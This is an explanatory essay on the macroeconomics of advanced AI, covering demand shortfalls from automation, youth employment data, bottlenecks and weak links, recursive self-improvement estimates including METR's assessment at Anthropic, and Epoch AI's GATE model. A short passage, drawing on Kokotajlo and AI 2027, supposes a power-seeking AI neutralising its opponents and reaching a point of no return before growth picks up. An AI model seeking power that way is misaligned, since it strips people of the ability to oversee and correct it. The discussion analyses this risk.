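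Economics writer Noah Smith complained in the Noahpinion post *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story* that the scenario has no explicit macroeconomic model, so readers can't see what it assumes about how the economy works or tell why the economy crashes. He separated the claim about which companies and jobs AI will disrupt from the claim that this will cause a crisis, since the first could be true without the second. Smith thought an AI boom could crash the economy in two vaguely plausible ways, but considered neither very likely.

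The memo's AI also seems too capable for the world the memo describes. By 2028, its AI systems write essentially all code and handle research tasks that take many weeks, and the best are much smarter than almost all humans at almost everything. In *AI 2027*, systems like these take over AI research and reach superintelligence within months. In Citrini's memo, people still run the companies and the government in 2028, and unemployment is about what it was after the 2008 crisis. AI that capable should put many more people out of work and make a takeoff a more urgent concern than mortgages, while much weaker AI would give companies less reason to lay off so many people so quickly.

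### When demand can fall

*Aggregate demand* is total spending by households, firms, government and foreigners. Moving income from workers to owners can reduce it because owners tend to have a lower *marginal propensity to consume*, meaning they spend a smaller share of each extra dollar.

Suppose automation moves $100 from workers, who spend 90 percent of any extra income, to owners, who spend 30 percent. Workers spend $90 less and owners spend $30 more, so their combined spending falls by $60. Total income is the same, but the owners want to save more of it than the workers did.

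Several responses can close the gap:

- **Investment.** Owners save $70 of the $100, and workers would have saved $10. The extra $60 of saving equals the gap, so if companies borrow it to build something, total spending is unchanged.
- **Lower prices.** If competition forces the employer to pass on the whole saving, its customers have $100 left over. Customers who spend like workers use $90 of it to buy other things, and the gap closes. If the employer passes on half, a gap of $30 remains.
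- **Policy.** The government could borrow about $67 and pay it to the workers, who would spend $60 of it. A central bank could cut interest rates to encourage borrowing.

If none of these happens, the shortfall grows, because shops that lose $60 of sales also pay out $60 less in wages and profits. If workers receive 60 percent of income and owners 40 percent, households spend an average of 66 cents of each extra dollar. The total fall in spending is then 60 / (1 − 0.66), or about $176.

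In Citrini's memo, the labour share of national income falls from 56 percent in 2024 to 46 percent in 2028. In a $32 trillion economy, that would move $3.2 trillion a year to owners and leave a $1.9 trillion gap in demand, or 6 percent of GDP. To fill that gap alone, annual investment would have to be $1.9 trillion higher, which is more than two and a half times the $725 billion that the four big technology companies planned to spend in 2026. Albrecht was right that owners' savings can finance investment, but there would have to be enough worth building to justify an increase this large.

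### A model with a slump and a boom

Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, a working paper from Universitat Pompeu Fabra, built the kind of model that Smith found missing. Nine tenths of the people in it are workers, who spend everything they earn. The rest are capitalists, who own all the equipment and save a larger share of their income as they get richer. Companies use equipment for every task they can automate and workers for the others. The share of tasks that companies can automate equals the share of income that goes to capitalists, and AI increases both. Wages in money terms adjust slowly, so a fall in demand can leave people unemployed.

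Workers buy goods worth exactly what they earn. The rest of the output has to go either to owners for their own consumption or into new equipment. If Y is output and J is the share of tasks that companies automate, then

J × Y = owners' consumption + investment.

If the central bank keeps the inflation-adjusted interest rate unchanged, the amount owners want to spend and invest depends only on their income, J × Y. That amount equals their income at only one level of income, so if J rises, Y has to fall enough to keep J × Y the same.

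In the paper's numerical example, J rises from 40 to 43 percent. Output starts at $100, with $40 going to owners and $60 to workers. It then settles at $93, with owners still getting $40 and workers getting $53. With full employment, the same technology would eventually have raised output by 10 percent. Each company automates to lower its costs and sell more, but together they reduce the income of one another's customers. Companies don't build more equipment, because weak sales cancel the advantage of having more tasks to automate.

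In this model, a shift of three percentage points is enough to cause a lasting slump if the central bank doesn't respond. Citadel Securities had argued that such a slump would need almost complete replacement of workers and several other unlikely conditions. If the central bank adjusts interest rates to keep everyone employed, the model's economy booms instead. Workers consume less at first, while companies build equipment, but end up consuming more than before the change.

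The central bank faces two difficulties in the model. Automation reduces the demand for workers, so keeping them all employed requires lower wages relative to prices. Since money wages are slow to fall, prices have to rise, and a central bank that refuses to accept the inflation causes unemployment. Later, after the investment boom, workers' low share of income keeps spending weak, which lowers the interest rate needed for full employment. That rate may fall below zero, which is lower than the central bank can set. Fornaro and Wolf suggest that governments tax owners to subsidise wages, because this lowers employers' costs and raises workers' income.

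In the example where interest rates reach zero, bonds initially pay only 0.5 percent after inflation. The 30-year real rate in the United States was 2.7 percent in May 2026, so rates appeared to have more room to fall before reaching zero. Inflation seems the more immediate obstacle, especially after the rise in oil prices that year.

In Caballero's model, which assumes that companies can sell everything they make, owners' saving keeps the AI boom going. Fornaro and Wolf drop that assumption, and in their model the same saving can cause a slump if interest rates don't fall far enough. They do not predict a slump, and they call their numbers "highly speculative". They also leave out the possibility that AI speeds up scientific discovery, which could encourage enough investment to raise demand.

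### Owners who have enough

Alex Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, considers a more extreme case in which owners have nearly everything they want. He starts with an island where 100 workers and 10 owners live on fish and coconuts. Each owner wants only 10 of each a day. When self-operating nets replace the fishermen, they move to the coconut groves, and workers may be better off because fish are cheap. When machines take over the groves too, the workers have no other work and earn nothing. The owners still want only 200 fish and coconuts in total, so machines that could supply 10,000 stand idle.

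Imas then puts numbers on a larger economy. Households spend a basic $38 whatever their income. Workers also spend 90 percent of what they earn, and owners spend 20 percent. With workers receiving 60 percent of income, the average is 62 percent, and output is

38 / (1 − 0.62) = 100.

AI then cuts the labour share to 5 percent and prices by 30 percent. The average share of income that people spend drops to 23.5 percent. Basic spending rises only to $40, because people already have most of what they want, and output falls to $40 / (1 − 0.235), or about $52.

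This result depends more on how little people want the cheaper goods than on the collapse in wages. If cheaper goods raise basic spending only to $40, output falls below 100 once the labour share drops from 60 to 57 percent. If they raise it by half, to $57, the labour share can fall to 33 percent before output falls below 100. If they raise it to more than $80, output grows even when workers earn nothing.

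The example also assumes that savings never become investment. Imas relaxes this assumption in a second version. Keeping output at 100 would then require investment to rise from 15 percent of output to more than 50 percent. He finds that unrealistic unless there are many more profitable things to build, and output in this version falls to about 37.

He doesn't expect any of this to happen. Labour's share would probably fall more slowly, people have always found new things to want, and governments would step in before the economy shrank. A public fund that owned shares in companies and paid everyone a dividend would keep people spending. He concludes that weak demand could push growth toward the lower end of current forecasts.

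Another reason to doubt the collapse is that an owner who has enough consumer goods may still want a rocket or a bigger data centre. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the money goes into robot factories, which don't need consumers as long as someone wants more robots. Output can therefore keep growing while very little of it goes to ordinary people, and GDP would be a poor measure of how they lived.

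Imas also describes a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues in which falling wages cause the opposite problem, too little saving. Young people save for retirement out of their wages, and these savings pay for the economy's equipment. Once software lasts long enough to compete with the people who write it, wages fall by 25 percent and the stock of equipment by 65 percent. National income first rises by 7.8 percent, then falls to 4.2 percent below its starting level. With a higher saving rate, the same technology leaves people permanently better off. But each period in the model lasts 30 to 40 years, so the decline would come too late to affect a scenario set in the next decade.

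### From weak demand back to AI progress

Both the Pompeu Fabra model and Imas's take the pace of AI progress as given, so neither can show how a slump would affect AI itself. Citrini's memo addresses this with the example of a company that used to spend $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI, and now spends $70 million and $20 million. Its total costs have fallen by $15 million, while its AI supplier earns four times as much from it.

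If a slump then forced the company to cut its AI budget by a tenth, it would still spend $18 million. The budget would have to fall by three quarters before the supplier's revenue from the company returned to its original level. So in the early stages of automation, AI revenue could easily rise despite weak demand, which could even speed up adoption because companies that lose sales look harder for savings. This can't go on indefinitely, because a company can replace a given employee only once, and after that its AI budget depends on how much it can sell. Competition among AI developers could also reduce the $20 million long before then.

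Weak demand also affects AI because a recession cuts the advertising income that helps companies pay for data centres. Citrini's memo nevertheless has the big cloud companies spending $150 billion to $200 billion a quarter during a credit crisis. That is $600 billion to $800 billion a year, roughly what the four largest planned for 2026, so spending in the memo has stopped growing. Even this may be too optimistic, given how much data centre builders borrow. In the real market fall of November 2026, which was far milder than the one in the memo, lenders charged the weaker AI companies much more to borrow. If private lenders and insurers were taking heavy losses on software loans, some would probably stop financing data centres.

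Lost wages matter more in a scenario with a longer takeoff. In *AI 2027*, large-scale layoffs of office workers could not begin before July 2027, five months before superintelligence. Citrini's writers expect well-paid workers to live off their savings for two or three quarters before they cut back. Most of the fall in spending would then come in 2028, too late to affect the takeoff. Frightened workers and investors might react sooner, but a forecaster who expects a five-month gap can reasonably leave lost wages out. If AI instead spends several years replacing office workers before it can automate its own research, weak demand has time to reduce the money available for the next generation of chips.

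### What had happened to jobs by late 2026

The clearest American evidence that AI affects jobs concerns young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) studied monthly records from ADP, the country's largest payroll software provider. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell 16 percent relative to other occupations, after allowing for changes that affected a whole company. Employment among experienced workers held steady. The losses were concentrated in occupations where AI does the work instead of helping with it, and employers adjusted the number of jobs more than pay.

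The gap had grown to 19 percent in the Stanford group's 2026 update, according to *Intelligence artificielle* (2026), from the French radio station Vibration. Employers seemed to be hiring fewer beginners rather than dismissing more, and the researchers cautioned that the correlation didn't prove AI was the only cause. *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη ωθεί τη Γενιά Ζ προς τα τεχνικά επαγγέλματα*, from the Greek business site newmoney, reported that young people's employment fell by 11 percent in the more exposed occupations and rose by 10 percent in the less exposed ones. These figures account for the gap, since 89 is 19 percent less than 110. They also suggest that some young people took other jobs, so the loss of income was smaller than the 19 percent gap might imply.

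That would help explain why *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment compared with older graduates or with young people without degrees. The paper used the US government's household survey for June to August 2026, when many new graduates were looking for work. Including people who wanted a job but weren't officially unemployed added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but there was still no significant increase in 2026. These figures count a graduate who takes a job in a café as employed, and newmoney put the share of recent graduates in jobs that don't require a degree at 42 percent.

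In Europe, the effect may extend beyond beginners. According to IT-Online's *AI and employment* (2026), the credit insurer Coface and the Observatory for Threatened and Emerging Jobs compared French job vacancies before and after the release of ChatGPT. In the third quarter of 2026, each additional 10 percentage points of exposure to AI was associated with 12.4 percent lower growth in vacancies within the same sector. The figure was 10.8 percent for Germany and 10.2 percent for Sweden. In France, the decline was similar for jobs requiring more than four years' experience and those requiring less than one.

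This contradicts the American results less than it seems to. Vacancies measure hiring, while payroll records cover everyone who has a job. If companies stop replacing experienced people who leave, vacancies fall at once but employment falls only gradually. Beginners have no jobs to keep, so a hiring freeze affects their employment first. The European study doesn't show that AI caused the gap, but the gap did not exist before ChatGPT and widened as AI improved.

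New jobs had made up for only part of this. In Britain, the rise in junior vacancies that mention AI offset a third of the fall in other junior vacancies, according to the chief economist of the job site Indeed, cited in *Kdo neumí s AI, má smůlu* on the Czech news site iDNES.cz.

SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers that summer, which has not been peer reviewed. About 3 percent said they had lost a job because of AI since 2023, while 9 percent credited AI with a promotion. The survey may miss some losses, because people don't always know why they lost a job and can't report jobs that employers never advertised.

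Even if the 3 percent figure is right, job losses of that size would have had a small effect on demand. If everyone who lost a job had earned an average wage and was still out of work, the lost pay would come to about 1.7 percent of GDP. At the spending rates from the $100 example, demand would fall by about 1 percent of GDP, or $320 billion a year. Capital spending by the largest cloud companies was on course to rise by about $360 billion in 2026. Some of that money bought imported equipment, but the increase could still have offset most of the fall in demand. Capital spending would offset further job losses only if it kept growing, and the forecasts that Vanguard collected show it levelling off after 2027.

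## Bottlenecks, relative prices and AI research inside companies

An employer who saves on wages spends the money elsewhere, and much of it ends up paying for work that AI can't yet do. If an architect's drawings make up $10,000 of the price of a $300,000 house and AI makes them free, the house becomes only about 3 percent cheaper. The rest of the price is for builders, timber and land, which are as scarce as before. Economists who expect AI to raise growth slowly rely mainly on this kind of bottleneck. Forecasters who leave the economy out reply that AI companies can speed up their own research long before houses get cheaper.

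### When half of all tasks become free

The *elasticity of substitution* measures how easily one task can replace another. Below one, the scarce task limits output, since no number of drawings makes up for a missing bricklayer. Suppose an economy consists of two equally important halves, with an elasticity of 0.5 between them. Output is then

Y = 1 / (½/a + ½/b),

where a and b are the amounts of work that people and machines do in each half. When a and b are both 1, output is 1.

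Now suppose AI makes the first half free, so a grows without limit. Then ½/a shrinks to zero and Y = 2b. If the workers from the first half are left idle, b remains 1 and output doubles. If they all move to the other half, b rises to 2 and output quadruples. The move may take years because workers have to retrain, for example from programming to bricklaying.

The same formula works for other shares of tasks:

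| Share of tasks that become free | Output if workers stay put | Output if they all move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |

These results depend heavily on the elasticity. If workers do not switch tasks, freeing half of the tasks raises output by only 26 percent at an elasticity of 0.25, but 16-fold at 0.8.

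Prices change even if AI makes the first half only ten times as productive. If workers don't move between the halves, total output rises 1.8-fold. A unit of work from the first half now costs a hundredth as much as a unit from the other half, and the first half's share of spending drops from 50 to 9 percent. Although the economy is larger and customers get ten times as much of the automated work, they spend about two thirds less on it than before. This makes it harder for an AI company to pay for data centres by selling such work, unless it has no close rivals and can charge just under the wages it replaces.

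### Chips, power and electricians

Inside a data centre, the elasticity is close to zero, because chips can't run without electricity. Suppose that $100 buys $60 of chips and $40 of everything else, including the building, the power supply and the electricians' work. AI helps engineers design chips that cost half as much for the same computation. The package now costs $70, so a fixed budget buys 43 percent more compute. But every AI company wants to build more, and they compete for the same electrical transformers and electricians. If this competition raises the other costs by half, the package costs $90 and the budget buys only 11 percent more compute. If the other costs double, the package costs $110 and the budget buys less compute than it did before chips became cheaper.

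How far such prices rise depends on how quickly supply responds. Suppose builders want 50 percent more electricians. If each 1 percent rise in pay attracts 2 percent more electricians, pay has to rise by 22 percent. If it attracts only half a percent more, pay has to rise by 125 percent. Few people can train as electricians within a year, so a sudden building boom is likely to be closer to the second case. Over a decade, people can retrain and manufacturers can open new transformer factories.

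In Dean's compute forecast for *AI 2027*, demand raises the price of chips, and the company pays whatever it has to. This simplification is reasonable for a nine-month takeoff that runs mostly on chips already installed. It works less well for the robot factories in the scenario's race ending, which need land, metal, power and construction workers all at once.

Some shortages don't respond quickly to price. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from The Economist showing that at least 20 American data-centre projects failed in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition. Over three years, developers cancelled $85 billion of projects. That is small beside the $725 billion that four companies planned to spend in 2026 alone, but opposition could grow as builders need more sites.

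### Weak links and full automation

The economists Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti call the scarce tasks weak links. They estimate how much automation contributed to growth over more than 40 years and use the result to project the effect of AI. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) reports that in their projection AI raises output by only 4 percent by 2040, which is about 0.3 percentage points of extra growth a year, and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100.

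Coey considers this a good way to measure past automation but doubts it will persuade anyone who expects rapid AI progress. In the model, new ideas improve all tasks alike, whereas real companies would put their effort into the bottlenecks, where a solution is worth most. The model also doesn't distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas, so AI can't speed up its own development in particular. And it has no digital workers, whose numbers could grow much faster than the human workforce. Coey admits that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a model with them.

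A more basic reply is that full automation removes the bottleneck. In the table, the limit on output disappears as the share of free tasks approaches 100 percent. Trammell and Korinek reviewed the economic research on systems that can do essentially all work. They find that fully automating production would greatly raise growth, because machines could then build more machines. Automating research and development would speed up this rise in growth but might not be enough to cause it.

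Both sides can therefore accept the formula and still disagree about how long the last tasks will take to automate. Weak links can hold growth down for decades if automation advances a few tasks at a time, as it has in the past. But if a single kind of AI learns nearly all office work within a few years, the weak links in that work disappear at almost the same time, and physical work would remain until robots could do it. AI 2027 automates research first and builds robots afterwards, so weak links should keep growth modest through most of its takeoff.

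### Why GDP may be the wrong thing to watch

Several years before AI 2027, Daniel Kokotajlo argued that world GDP is a poor measure of how fast an AI takeoff is. The AI researcher Paul Christiano had proposed counting a takeoff as slow if world output doubled over four years before it first doubled in a single year. Kokotajlo cared more about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the danger from AI. He thought this could easily happen before economic growth picked up.

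More capable AI leads to both faster growth and the point of no return, but after different delays. Companies have to design products, build factories and displace established firms before growth rises. An AI system that sought power would only have to neutralise its opponents, which might be quicker. An AI that cost $1 million a day would be too expensive to replace office workers, but a political faction might still pay for its advice. A company or government might also keep its best AI to itself, as OpenBrain does until July 2027.

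Kokotajlo also pointed to European colonisation. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, yet world growth did not really take off until around 1850. A reader objected that growth in the leading countries was already unusual by then. Britain's population had grown 0.39 percent a year from 1500 to 1700, nearly three times its rate over the previous five centuries. Kokotajlo agreed that output in the most advanced countries would be a better measure than world GDP, and that the history supported him less than he had thought. He also considered AI companies' share prices a significantly better measure than world GDP, though still not a great one.

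His argument is a convincing warning against waiting for GDP figures before worrying about AI. Weak links strengthen it, because they allow very capable AI to exist alongside ordinary growth. But the argument is about AI's effect on the economy, and AI companies also depend on the economy for chips and money. A credit crunch could cut off both while GDP was growing normally.

### How strong the research loop is

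Companies could do without that help if advances in AI sped up AI research enough. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by nine economists led by Tom Cunningham of METR, defines a *self-sustaining acceleration* as one that continues even if outside inputs, such as researchers and training compute, stop growing.

This is a demanding condition because discoveries get harder. According to the paper's rough estimates, algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, while research effort has also about tripled. Each doubling of efficiency has therefore required a doubling of effort. For progress to sustain itself, better AI has to supply the extra effort without any help from more people or chips. The condition is

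r × u × c > 1.

Here r, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, is about 1. u is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. c measures how much the index rises as algorithms improve, and is about 6.5, so doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. u therefore has to be more than 1/6.5, or about 15 percent per point.

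To see how close companies are, the economists compare two of Anthropic's models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies had not established that AI made programmers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, so the fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported in April 2026 works out to about 9 percent per point. With a gain of that size per point, AI research would slow down if its outside inputs stopped growing.

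Even an average of 9 percent is probably too high, because staff tend to overestimate the speed-up and their own work is only part of research. If that work accounts for a third of research costs, as one estimate of the cost of training models suggests, making it four times as productive raises total effort only about 1.6-fold, or 3 percent per point.

But an average doesn't show whether the effect has grown recently. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last 8 of the 16 points, AI was adding about 17 percent per point by the end, enough to pass the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon. The threshold is also uncertain. They cite one estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, rather than three times, which would lower the threshold to about 7 percent if everything else stayed the same.

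Spending on AI labour provides another check on u. In the paper, u can also be calculated by multiplying the share of research spending that goes on running AI by a number between 0.15 and 0.3, which reflects how much a better model is worth compared with more copies of the old one. For u to reach 15 percent, at least half of research spending would have to go on running AI. There are no public data on the current share, but it seems to be rising fast at OpenAI. The median researcher's use of coding agents there reached $2,400 a day at list prices in October, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which would be $600,000 a year over 250 working days.

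OpenAI also found weak links within research. Its agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35 percent of those that involved launching one. If AI improves only some parts of the work, progress may speed up briefly and then stall. For example, if two steps in training use equal resources and AI reduces one step's use to zero, efficiency doubles, but further improvement has to come from the other step. Two of the paper's authors nevertheless wrote in a note for METR (2026) that the evidence for any particular bottleneck was not overwhelming.

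### What METR found at Anthropic

METR investigated AI research at Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. Anthropic gave it benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training compute and staffing, and interviews with about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

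In the main measurement, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The result depends on how METR analyses the benchmarks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other methods give 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. The index also favours tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes. Either could make the speed-up look larger than it was.

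METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. In informal polls, Anthropic staff using the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, but METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. People inside Anthropic may know more than outsiders can check, because the company removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the removal in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that explaining what drove the speed-up would help others go faster.

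If algorithms account for half of AI progress, as the AI Futures Project estimates, overall progress doubles only when algorithmic research runs about three times as fast. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain reaches that speed in January 2027, so a doubling would put Anthropic about three months ahead of the scenario. But if overall progress was only 1.3 times as fast, algorithmic research was 1.6 times as fast, close to the scenario's figure for early 2026.

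In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that a naive extrapolation puts fully recursive self-improvement less than a year away. METR's estimates range too widely to support much confidence in that date.

METR's findings support the claim that AI research can accelerate inside a company before GDP moves. They are also some evidence that it can keep accelerating through a takeoff as short as the one in AI 2027, since METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months. METR had little confidence in this assessment because it had changed its view of the bottlenecks several times.

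The findings don't show that Anthropic could have done the same without outside money. Training compute kept growing, though no faster than before, and someone had to pay for it. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when the assessment appeared. In Cunningham's terms, METR found an acceleration but didn't show that it was self-sustaining.

### Whether experiments bring the economy back in

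AI may write the code for an experiment in minutes, but running the experiment still takes chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10 percent. Workers displaced from one task can ease a labour shortage in another, but moving researchers between tasks doesn't add chips. If labour makes up a third of research costs and the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 0.5, even unlimited free AI labour can raise research effort by at most 50 percent while compute stays fixed. If the elasticity is 1, a hundredfold increase in labour raises effort 4.6-fold. Attempts to measure the elasticity have been inconclusive.

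METR's estimate is some evidence against the stricter limit. If AI caused 80 percent of a doubling in progress, it must have made algorithmic research about 2.6 times as fast, well above the limit of 1.5. AI may be helping researchers choose better experiments or get more out of each chip. At the low end of METR's range, though, the same calculation gives just under 1.5, so the limit could still hold.

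Compute also matters because some algorithms work much better at large scale, so a company may need more chips to benefit from them. If compute grows more slowly, algorithmic progress may slow too. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, combine past trends with a model of how compute and algorithms raise the length of task AI can handle. They conclude that the growth rate of this length is proportional to the growth rate of compute, so if compute grows half as fast, so does the length. Using OpenAI's projections of its computing power, they find that AI able to complete month-long tasks 80 percent of the time arrives seven years later than a simple extension of the trend suggests. The delay is so long because, in their model, algorithmic progress cannot make up for slower growth in compute.

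Experiments therefore tie AI research to the economy, because companies have to buy the chips. This link can also speed up AI progress. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research fields that help one another and an economy that pays for the research. In the model, growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

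Two fields can sustain an acceleration together even if neither could do so alone. Suppose a 1 percent improvement in software raises yearly progress in software by 0.8 percent and in hardware by 0.3 percent, while a 1 percent improvement in hardware raises yearly progress in software by 0.4 percent and in hardware by 0.5 percent. Neither field can sustain an acceleration by itself, because 0.8 and 0.5 are both below 1. Their combined strength is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of these four effects, which is about 1.03 and therefore high enough.

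In a simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues fully automate software research and automate 5 percent of the work in other sectors. The model reaches a singularity, or infinite output, within six years. Since real output can't be infinite, the result is better read as extremely fast growth that would continue until something outside the model stopped it. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation spreads quickly enough. The result supports the idea that AI research can start an explosion, but automation in the rest of the economy contributes to it. Six years also leaves far more time for wages, interest rates and construction costs to respond than the nine months in AI 2027.

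Cunningham and colleagues describe similar economic loops but don't estimate their strength, partly because they expect the loops to work more slowly. Their equations also apply to a single company, with revenue in place of GDP, and the figures they cite allow a rough calculation. The research loop has a strength of about 0.56. Each year, AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled and the leading score on the Epoch index has risen by about 15 points. If better AI caused all of that revenue growth, and companies bought training compute in proportion to their revenue, the revenue loop would add about 0.48. The total would be 1.04, just enough for self-sustaining acceleration, and chips for experiments would add more.

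Better AI can't be the only cause of the revenue growth, since companies also hired salespeople and customers learned to use the products. If better AI caused half of the growth, the total would be 0.80 before counting the chips for experiments. The loop would be even weaker if AI became much better at research than at work that customers pay for. GDP would then barely change, as Kokotajlo expected, and so would the revenue that pays for the next data centre.

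The calculation also assumes that a company can buy more chips without raising their price much. That is realistic for one small buyer but not for a whole industry expanding at once. If doubling the budget bought only 50 percent more compute, the revenue loop would weaken from 0.48 to 0.28. Even if better AI had caused all the revenue growth, the total would fall from 1.04 to 0.84.

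## Forecasts that include the economy

A few forecasters have modelled the whole economy alongside AI. In some of their models, AI raises output and the extra output pays for more AI. Others start from an assumed path of AI progress and calculate its effects on growth, wages and jobs. Models of the second kind can produce detailed figures for unemployment in 2030, but changes in the modelled economy can't speed up or slow down AI progress.

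### How GATE turns money into computing power

The most detailed two-way model is Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous. It is an integrated assessment model, the type that climate economists use to link emissions, temperatures and economic output. One module turns money into effective compute, another turns effective compute into automated tasks, and a third turns the work of people and machines into output. Part of that output goes back into the first module as investment.

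The money pays for chips and data centres, research on better chips, and research on better algorithms. Effective compute C then changes each year by

s × C − δ × C + I × H × S.

Here I is new hardware valued at its ordinary price, H is the computation per dollar of hardware, and S is the efficiency of the algorithms, which grows at rate s. About 30 percent of hardware wears out or becomes obsolete each year, and δ is that share.

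Better algorithms make every installed chip more productive, while better chip designs improve only new purchases. Suppose an economy has 100 units of effective compute, loses 30 in a year and buys 80, which leaves 150. If algorithms become twice as efficient that year, the 150 units become 300. If chips instead deliver twice as much compute for the money, the 80 new units become 160 and the total is 230.

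Fast expansion costs more than slow expansion, because chip factories and their suppliers can't grow overnight. To enlarge its stock of chips by a fraction x in one year, the economy has to pay

[(1 + a × x)^χ − 1] / (χ × a)

times the ordinary price of the existing stock. The symbol χ (chi) sets how steeply costs rise, and Epoch AI considers values above 2. With χ at 3 and a at one year, enlarging the stock by half costs 58 percent more than the chips' ordinary price. Doubling it costs 2.3 times the ordinary price, and tripling it 4.3 times. These costs stand in for the rising prices of transformers and electricians, although GATE has no market in which anyone buys either.

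### From computing power to automated tasks

GATE ranks all the work in the economy from the easiest to the hardest to automate. Users of the model choose how much effective compute it would take to train an AI that can do all of it, and how far below that level automation begins. The distance between the two levels, in powers of ten, is the *FLOP gap* (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation). Within the gap, each tenfold increase in training compute automates the same additional share of tasks.

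For example, suppose that full automation takes 10³⁶ operations, the gap is five powers of ten, and machines already do 10 percent of tasks. Automation then picks up at 10³¹ operations, and each tenfold increase adds 18 percentage points, so AI can do 46 percent of tasks at 10³³. If the gap is eight powers of ten instead, automation picks up at 10²⁸, and AI can do 66 percent of tasks at 10³³. With a narrower gap, automation picks up later but proceeds faster.

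Training determines which tasks AI can do, and the compute used to run the trained system determines how much of each task gets done. GATE counts "digital workers" by dividing the compute available for a task by the compute needed to match one person. It also assumes that a system can make up for less training by running longer. In one of the paper's examples, 100 times as much running compute replaces a tenfold increase in training. This substitution works only over a few powers of ten, so a small model can't do the hardest tasks however long it runs.

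### From output back to investment

In the third module, people and digital workers perform tasks that complement one another, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.6 by default, so tasks that AI can't yet do hold back output. An imaginary planner divides the output among consumption, chips, the two kinds of AI research, and ordinary buildings and machines, aiming to give a typical household the best consumption over all future years. The planner invests heavily in AI if the later gains justify consuming less now.

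In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) run the model with its default settings and find that world output can grow more than 20 percent a year when AI can do just 30 percent of tasks. Growth above 30 percent a year, the usual threshold for "explosive" growth, requires AI to be able to do 50 to 70 percent of tasks. They had expected the unautomated tasks to hold growth back more.

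A simplified calculation shows where such growth comes from. If automated tasks become practically free and displaced workers move to the remaining ones, the economy's effective labour is proportional to (1 − f)^−2.5, where f is the automated share of tasks. Raising f from 10 to 30 percent increases effective labour about 1.9-fold. If labour accounts for 60 percent of production costs, output rises by about 47 percent before anyone builds more ordinary equipment. That is growth of about 4 percent a year if the change takes ten years, or 21 percent a year if it takes two.

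Growth therefore reaches 20 percent at 30 percent automation only if automation is fast, with AI taking over a fifth of the economy's tasks within a couple of years. Whether that happens depends on the planner's willingness to invest.

### Growth with the frictions switched on

In the default run, world output grows 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves consider extremely unlikely. Epoch AI added three optional frictions to make the model's forecasts more conservative.

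One friction makes research look less valuable to the planner than it is, because a company can't keep all the benefits of its discoveries. Another makes the planner unsure how far automation can go. The third keeps displaced workers from moving to other tasks. In the simplified calculation above, this friction alone cuts the gain in output from 47 to 26 percent.

Potlogea and Ho find that with all three included, the economy grows 12 percent a year when AI can do 40 percent of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their peak. Growth still becomes explosive around full automation.

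The uncertainty in this run is milder than it sounds. The planner starts with a 50 percent chance that automation will never get past 30 percent of tasks, but once AI passes that level, the planner knows that full automation is possible. At 40 percent, real investors would still be wondering whether the next tenfold increase in compute was worth its price.

### A $25 trillion investment that nobody made

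GATE also calculates that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or about 24 percent of world output. By Vanguard's figures, that is about 60 times the capital spending of the largest cloud companies that year. When the model accounts for doubts about automation and undervalued research, the figure drops to 15 percent of world output, still nearly 40 times what these companies spent.

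Potlogea and Ho say the number is so large because full automation would be worth so much. Workers worldwide earn around $50 trillion a year, and owners of AI that could do all their work would capture much of that. Even a very large investment could therefore pay off if it brought full automation a few years closer. They list several possible reasons for the difference between the model's result and actual investment, such as fear of regulation or taxes, the cost of robots, and mistakes in the model. They still treat the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI.

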